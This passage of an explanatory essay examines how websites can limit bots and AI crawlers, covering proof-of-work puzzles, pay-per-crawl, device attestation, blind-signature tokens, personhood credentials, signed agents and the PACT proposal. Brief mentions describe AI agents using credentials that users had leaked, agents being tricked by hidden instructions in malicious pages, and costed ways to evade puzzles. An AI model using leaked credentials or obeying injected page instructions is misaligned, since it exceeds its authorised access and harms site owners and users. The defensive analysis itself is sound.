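- a million pages take 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours on one processor.

If a processor rents for 5 cents an hour, the million pages cost an attacker about 91 cents. The most expensive scraping services that TollBit found charge $22.50 per thousand pages, or $22,500 for a million, so an extra 91 cents would be negligible to their customers.

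Even this calculation overstates the puzzle's effect, because a visitor who solves it once normally gets a pass for a week. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy counted 11,508 websites that used Anubis. He calculated that one small cloud server, of a type Google offers for free, could earn passes for all of them in about six minutes.

Making the puzzle harder hurts human visitors before it hurts attackers. To make each page cost 4 cents, about what the solver Halligan spends to pass a picture puzzle, the library would have to keep the visitor's computer busy for 48 minutes. Attackers can also use graphics cards, which calculate the puzzle's hashes thousands of times faster than a browser, or hijacked devices whose owners pay for the electricity. For the botnet of a million devices, the puzzle would add a fraction of a second of work to each search.

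Site operators can reply that Anubis worked anyway. When GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, put it in front of its code-hosting site in March 2025, the site received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and only about 3 per cent passed. A few of the failures were presumably people who gave up or whose browsers couldn't run the puzzle, but the load on the server fell enormously. The computing work the puzzle requires can't explain this result, because crude crawlers download pages without running the programs inside them and so never attempt the puzzle, however easy it is.

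Anubis is therefore useful mainly as a test of whether the visitor runs a real browser, and crawlers can learn to pass that test. Codeberg, another code-hosting site, reported in August 2025 that some crawlers had started solving Anubis's puzzles. Many scraping services already load pages in full browsers on rented servers, which would solve the puzzle automatically. Anubis may still be the cheapest remedy for a small library troubled by crude crawlers, but it offers very little protection against someone deliberately targeting the library.

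### Charging for access

Charging money can burden an attacker much more than requiring computing time. If the library charged one cent per search, the botnet making 1,667 searches a second would pay $1.4 million a day.

In July 2025, Cloudflare started testing a scheme, described in its *Introducing pay per crawl*, that lets a website's owner admit a crawler free, block it, or charge it a fixed price per request. A crawler that hasn't offered to pay receives the response "402 Payment Required" along with the price. Cloudflare handles the payment. The crawler must identify itself with a cryptographic signature so that others can't impersonate it. eWeek's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Crawlers By Default, Lets Creators Monetize Their Content* points out that charging a crawler whose owner has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare amounts to blocking it.

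A price per fetch turned out to be a crude measure of a page's value, because an AI company may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. In July 2026 Cloudflare therefore began experimenting with payment based on use. Conroy names two AI search companies as partners. Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results, and You.com lets agents buy individual pieces of content when they need them.

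Cloudflare also plans to let website owners charge any program for anything, including data and software tools. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) describes payments in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The buyer needs no account or previous relationship with the seller, because proof of payment is enough to get access. In July 2026 the system had only a waiting list.

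Most of the companies that pay want to be seen paying. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They work for Cloudflare, which hopes to run this market, but they acknowledge that such deals probably won't replace all the income publishers have lost. Small websites have less to bargain with, and a library catalogue may have nothing that an AI company would pay for.

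Websites find it harder to refuse crawlers whose operators don't pay when the same crawlers are used for search. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler both for search and for other purposes, including AI training. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would block those crawlers on websites that refused training, which would also have removed the websites from search results over time. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that Cloudflare changed the plan. Websites can now refuse training and still let in the three companies' crawlers for search, on the understanding that the companies will respect the refusal. Cloudflare says that 17 per cent of website owners restrict AI training but fewer than 1 per cent block search crawlers, which explains why it changed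 the plan.

A bot can avoid all these charges by passing for a person, because a library won't charge its human readers. The botnet in the example would pay nothing. Charging everyone would prevent this, but it would also shut out readers who can't or won't pay.

Rules that apply only to bots that identify themselves can encourage operators to disguise their bots. Cloudflare now recommends that new websites block AI agents on pages with ads, so an agent that identifies itself may be refused where a disguised one gets in. TechnologyChecker found that 37.3 per cent of crawlers' requests on Cloudflare's network returned an error such as "forbidden" or "payment required" in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.4 per cent a year earlier. Some of those errors were for pages that no longer exist, but many were refusals.

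A company whose crawler keeps being refused can buy the pages from a scraping service instead. At TollBit's highest price, that costs 2.25 cents a page. Publishers could give AI companies a reason to pay for authorised access by charging less than the scraping services do. This wouldn't deter a botnet operator who only wants to exhaust the server, because they don't need the pages and so have no reason to pay for them.

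## Proving that a visitor is a person or a known agent

A website can charge bots and let readers in free only if it can tell them apart. Puzzles and behaviour checks test what a visitor can do, so they get weaker as AI models improve. A website can instead ask visitors to show something they hold. A bank card, for example, has a chip containing a secret that the bank put there, so a shop doesn't test whether the customer behaves like an account holder.

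An AI agent can't guess a well-made secret key, however well it sees or reasons. But it can use a key that somebody gave it, sold it or failed to protect, so a key's value as proof depends on who issues the keys and how many one person can get.

### Attestation by the device

One way to hand out keys is to build them into devices. In attestation, a device or its maker signs a statement that the device is genuine and unmodified. The maker puts a secret key in a protected chip, where even the owner can't read it. To check a device, a website sends it a random number. The chip signs this number together with a description of the running software, and the maker or another trusted company confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. The number changes each time, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded answer.

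Attestation would stop many hijacked household devices from posing as ordinary phones. Google described the television boxes in the Badbox 2.0 botnet as uncertified, so they would presumably fail attestation. But a genuine phone passes no matter who is using it, and criminals already run "phone farms", racks of real phones controlled by software. Suppose a used phone costs $100 and can pass attestation 100 times a day. Over a year, it would pass 36,500 times at about 0.3 cents each, far less than the 4 cents it costs to pass a puzzle with the solver Halligan. A website that accepts attestation therefore needs a strict limit per device.

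### Tokens that nobody can trace

If a phone signed every visit with the same key, websites could combine their records to track its owner across the web. Privacy Pass, a standard for anonymous tokens, avoids this. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, says developers created it in 2018 to spare users of the Tor network some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. A visitor solves one CAPTCHA and receives several tokens, then gives one to each later website instead of solving another CAPTCHA. The website can check that a token is valid, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell who received it.

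One way to do this is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. The issuer signs a token without seeing it. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes N = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. Every result is the remainder after division by 33.

1. The visitor's browser chooses a token, 5, and a secret random number, r = 2.
2. It blinds the token by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends only the 7 to the issuer.
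3. The issuer checks that the visitor deserves a token and signs the 7 with its secret number. 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves 28.
4. The browser removes the blinding by dividing 28 by r, which gives 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5.
5. The browser later shows 5 and 14 to a website, which calculates 14³ = 2,744. This leaves 5, so the signature is valid. In mathematical notation, 14³ ≡ 5 (mod 33).

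Step 4 works because raising r³ to the 7th power gives r²¹, which leaves the same remainder as r. So 28 is r times the signature on 5, and dividing by r leaves the signature.

The issuer's records contain 7 and 28, while the website's contain 5 and 14. Even if the two compare records, they can't match them. The 7 could have come from the token 5 with r = 2, but also from the token 10 with r = 16. Each of the 20 possible tokens that share no factor with 33 gives 7 for exactly one r. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the records don't contain the information needed to match them.

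Signatures in this example are easy to forge, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and use those factors to work out d. Real keys commonly have more than 600 digits, and no known computer can factor them. Real systems also scramble the token before signing it, since otherwise a forger could pick any signature, cube it and present the result as the token. The website must also keep a list of spent tokens, because a copied token is as valid as the original.

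In *Private Access Tokens* (2021), Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues at Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare described a protocol that lets a service limit access without tracking who its visitors are. Apple introduced a system of the same name in 2022. In Apple's system, Apple checks the device and passes its blinded request to a separate issuer, which signs it. The device then unblinds the token and shows it to the website. Apple knows which device asked but not which website it is visiting, and the issuer doesn't know which device asked. Mozilla notes that Apple and the issuer could track users if they colluded.

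### One credential per person

A blind token shows that an issuer approved somebody, but a person with ten phones can collect ten times as many tokens. In August 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and 29 co-authors proposed a stricter proof in *Personhood credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. The issuer gives each person only one, and the holder can use it without revealing who they are. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems can't currently turn up in person at an office or break modern cryptography.

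The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, so two websites can't tell that they have the same visitor. In one design, the issuer checks the person's identity, perhaps against a passport, and adds a code derived from a secret on their phone to a list of enrolled people. When the person opens an account, the phone combines the secret with the website's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to somebody on the list without revealing who. If the person tries to open a second account on that website, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the website can refuse.

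World ID, the best-known system of this kind, checks people's eyes instead of their documents. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, built a metal sphere called the Orb that photographs the iris. Its software converts the photograph into a code and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled. If none match, the person receives a World ID on their phone and can then prove to an app that they are enrolled and haven't signed up for it before.

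Copying a credential doesn't get around the limit, because a thousand bots using one person's secret would all have the same pseudonym on a given website and have to share one account.

### Agents that sign their requests

Signed agents and some crawlers identify themselves with digital signatures, for which Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard. The operator signs with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures.

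OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how ChatGPT's cloud browser, which fetches pages for users, signs its requests. The browser adds three lines to each request, containing the signature, a description of what it covers, and the name of the site where OpenAI publishes its public keys. The library's content delivery network fetches a key from that site and uses it to check the signature. Another program can copy the agent's name, as bots have long done, but it can't produce a valid signature for a new request.

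A signature makes an agent easy to admit or refuse, but it proves only that OpenAI's system sent the request. It doesn't identify the user or show what the user wants, and if a malicious web page tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agent's requests still carry a valid signature.

### PACT, a proposal to combine the two

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, would cover both people and the agents that work for them. TechSpot reports that Cloudflare is developing it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the shopping-software company Shopify. Its aim is narrower than proving that a visitor is a person. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that bots do harm by operating at scale, so a website only needs to know that each visitor stays within a reasonable limit, not who the visitor is or what software they run.

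A limit fails if attackers can keep getting new identities, so it has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an old account. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, sets out the technical design.

Suppose a reader pays for a VPN, a service that hides her home IP address. The VPN company acts as an "anchor", in the draft's terms, and gives her browser a one-time token called an endorsement. When she opens the library's catalogue, her browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance. The library learns that some company it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one.

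Before each search, the library learns only whether her balance is high enough. It can then raise or lower the balance without seeing it. If she behaves well, she can gradually earn more searches. If a bot is using her browser to flood the catalogue, the library can lower the balance or refuse to return the credential. It can't link two of her visits, and it accepts each endorsement only once, so she can't reset her balance by reusing one.

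Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a related scheme that also lets only one request at a time use a credential. That would make a single credential hard to share among a thousand bots. According to the slides, Cloudflare and Google were exploring the scheme as a way to limit AI agents.

Hiding the anchor prevents the library from giving a reader with a ten-year-old paid account a larger starting balance than a reader whose anchor accepts almost anybody, because the difference would reveal something about the anchor. Mozilla therefore expects websites to set the starting balance for the weakest anchor they accept. Schlesinger and his co-authors even allow anchors that vouch for anyone who solves a CAPTCHA.

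### How widespread these systems are

PACT is still at an early stage. Trouton (2025), of Google, proposed that the anti-fraud group of the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body, discuss it that December. Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London the following May. According to Schlesinger (2026), participants prioritised reducing the checks people face, and thought browser agents should benefit too. The companies announced the project on 22 June, and the technical draft followed on 6 July.

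Any engineer can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and this one expires on 7 January 2027 unless someone updates it. The IETF has set up an email list to discuss the design, outside any formal working group. At the end of July, Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* found nothing that a website could install.

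| System | Who can use it | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Private Access Tokens | Owners of recent Apple devices | In use since 2022 |
| World ID | People who have had their eyes scanned | About 12 million by May 2025 |
| Web Bot Auth | Operators of agents and crawlers | Four services recognise ChatGPT's cloud browser |
| PACT | Nobody yet | Draft of July 2026 |

World ID had 12 million people, about one in 700 of the world's population. A website that required it would turn away nearly everyone, so at that level of adoption, websites could only offer World ID as one of several ways to gain access.

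The four services that recognise OpenAI's signatures are Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel. Vercel, which hosts websites, lets the agent in by default, while customers of the other three can let it in by changing a setting. Owners of websites that use any of these services can therefore admit signed agents without writing software.

Privacy Pass is more common where users don't see it. Mozilla's examples are Apple's Private Relay, which hides users' IP addresses; a similar feature in Chrome; and the search company Kagi. In those systems a few companies agreed in advance whose tokens to accept, but on the open web millions of websites would have to make that decision.

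### What rented and stolen credentials can buy

A credential shows that somebody enrolled, but not that a person is using the website now. Its owner may have lent it to an agent, sold it or lost control of the phone that holds it. OpenAI's agents, for example, were able to use credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public.

What a credential system can enforce is a ceiling:

accounts obtainable = credentials held × limit per credential.

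If a ticket shop allows one account per personhood credential, an attacker who holds 500 credentials can open at most 500 accounts. If the shop relies only on a CAPTCHA, the attacker can open as many accounts as they can pay for, at about 4 cents each.

The ceiling's effect depends on the price of a credential. In 2023 cryptocurrency news sites reported that people were selling verified World ID accounts to buyers in China for about $30, or 750 times the price of a solved puzzle. A spammer who earns 25 cents per fake account would lose money on a single website, but could break even by using the credential on 120 websites. The privacy protections make this easier, because each website sees a different pseudonym and one that bans the spammer can't warn the others. A ticket reseller who makes $50 on each ticket could recover the price of the credential with one sale.

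PACT could partly solve this problem by letting a group of websites share one balance. Abuse on one site would then reduce the visitor's access to all of them, still without revealing which sites the visitor had used.

Hijacked devices are harder to deal with. A camera holds no credentials, but a phone or laptop may hold several. A protected chip can stop an intruder from copying a credential's secret, but the intruder can still use the credential while controlling the device. A botnet of a million ordinary laptops might therefore hold about a million genuine credentials, and websites that punished the abuse would punish the laptops' owners.

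Even so, a limit per credential could make an application-layer flood much harder to sustain. The million devices that slowly search the library's catalogue together make 144 million searches a day. If each credential allowed only 30 searches, the botnet would need 4.8 million new ones a day.

PACT's weak point is its treatment of visitors without credentials. Mozilla wants websites to let them solve a CAPTCHA or create an account so that nobody is locked out, but the botnet could do the same. Solving 4.8 million puzzles a day would cost $192,000 a day at Halligan's price, but about 3,200 laptops running the free models that passed reCAPTCHA could do it for little more than the price of electricity.

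The limit also has to apply over short periods. An attacker with 10,000 credentials, each allowing 30 searches a day, could make 300,000 searches in a day, an average of 3.5 a second. But by making them all in one burst, the attacker could keep the database at its breaking point of 1,000 searches a second for five minutes, and do the same the next day.

None of this helps against a volumetric flood, which fills the connection before the library's server can request a token. Worms can also spread without an account. Slammer took over each machine with a single packet, sent to a program that didn't check who sent it. A credential check in front of a website could hide a flaw from attackers who scan the whole internet, but anyone with a valid credential could still exploit it.

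Signatures are even less of an obstacle, because an attacker can leave them out. Its requests would then be unsigned, like those of nearly all the library's human readers. Signatures mainly protect honest agents, because the library can recognise them and avoid blocking them by mistake when it treats suspicious traffic more strictly.

### Privacy and people without the right papers

An untraceable token can still reveal that a visitor has probably been to a particular clinic or newspaper, if the website can see who issued it. Mozilla adds that a list of all the issuers someone has used could identify them almost like a fingerprint. PACT's design hides the anchor for this reason, but Schlesinger and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect visitors to a website that accepts only one anchor. A visitor's internet address and the timing of their requests can also identify them, regardless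 of the cryptography.

People who scan their eyes take a different risk, because they can't replace their irises as they would a password if the data leaks. The makers of World ID say that the Orb normally deletes its photographs, and that the coded information is split between several organisations, with each part useless without the others. Kenya suspended the project in 2023 and Spain ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, partly because of concerns about consent and the scanning of minors. The project also gave people cryptocurrency for enrolling, which makes it harder to argue that poor people agreed freely.

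Many people couldn't easily get a credential. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others share a phone, use one too old for attestation, or have replaced their phone's software with a version the maker doesn't approve. Strict checks on people who rent cloud computers raise a similar problem, but far more people need to read web pages than rent servers.

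Adler and his co-authors would address this by having several issuers, so that a person who can't satisfy one might satisfy another. But if a website accepts five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can enrol with all five and open five accounts. The issuers could prevent this by comparing lists, but people would then have to trust them with more information. For most purposes, five accounts per person would still be much better than an unlimited number, so websites can probably accept several issuers. They also need a way in for people who have no credential, and attackers will use it as well.

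### Who decides which proofs count

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to browsers. A website would have asked for a signed statement about the visitor's device, operating system and browser, and decided whether to continue. The engineers hoped this would help websites detect fake devices and automated browsers with less tracking of users.

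Opponents objected that the proposal would let a few companies decide which software could use the web. According to Mozilla, the company issuing the statement would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and each website could then decide which browsers to admit. If websites admitted only browsers on a list, a new browser would have had almost no chance of succeeding. Google was an especially awkward sponsor because it makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising.

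The proposal's engineers considered having browsers withhold the statement from a small random share of visits, so that websites couldn't refuse everybody who lacked one. This safeguard might have protected unusual browsers, but websites would have wanted it removed because bots without a statement would have looked like the randomly chosen visitors. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023.

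Apple's tokens caused less of an outcry, perhaps because the only effect people notice is seeing fewer CAPTCHAs. Mozilla credits Apple with protecting privacy and showing that limits per device work, but objects that access to the web could come to depend on buying expensive hardware from a few manufacturers.

PACT would allow any website to vouch for its users, and each website would choose whose endorsements to accept. This would remove the device makers' veto but wouldn't guarantee an open market. A small library has no time to study hundreds of possible endorsers and would probably accept the few that its content delivery network recommends. If those were all large technology companies, a reader without an account at any of them would have to go back to solving CAPTCHAs.

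Privacy makes this harder to avoid. When a bot misbehaves, the library can't see which anchor vouched for it, so it can't judge a new anchor by experience. Mozilla acknowledges that cautious websites might then choose only established anchors, which would create new gatekeepers. It suggests that browsers could send encrypted reports which several organisations would have to combine. The combined reports would show how much abuse came through each anchor without revealing any single visitor's choice. A small anchor may not have enough users to produce a meaningful score, and the designers still have to work out many details.

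### Personal agents and unpaid crawlers

The EFF (2026), a digital-rights organisation, objects to Web Bot Auth because signatures would make it easier for websites to block anyone they choose. It accepts that protecting websites from bots that overload them is worthwhile, but argues that websites admitting only an approved list of signed bots could demand payment from everyone on it, or keep out competitors and critics. Those harmed might include archivists, journalists looking for discrimination, and people with disabilities who rely on automated tools.

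Websites can already block all these programs, and often do so by blocking whole cloud providers. A signature at least lets an owner make an exception for the Internet Archive. The EFF is reasonably concerned about what happens when exceptions become the normal way to get access, since owners who lose little by refusing an unknown bot have no strong reason to consider its request.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a less revealing method. A bot proves that it belongs to a permitted group and stays within its limit, without showing which member sent the request. A website then couldn't single out one journalist's crawler within the group, but it could still refuse the whole group or set a price for joining it.

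Websites are less likely to recognise agents that work for one person. OpenAI can publish its keys and persuade Cloudflare to recognise them. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also publish a key, but few websites would have any reason to trust it. Recognition doesn't give an agent full access. OpenAI's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments when it launched, so it could look up a library book but not renew one.

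Under PACT, a home-made agent could use its owner's credential. Schlesinger and colleagues say that the credential alone wouldn't reveal whether the person or the agent was making the request. If the agent broke the rules, its owner would lose access. That seems fair if the owner told the agent to copy a site's whole catalogue, but harsh if the agent followed instructions hidden in a malicious page.

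It is less certain what PACT would do for agents with no person behind them. Search Engine Journal says PACT doesn't address them. The technical draft says the same design could serve independent crawlers, and Mozilla suggests that operators could vouch for their own agents. Websites could then accept or refuse each operator's endorsements, so a new company's agents would need websites to trust them before they had any record of good behaviour, as a new browser would have under Google's abandoned plan.
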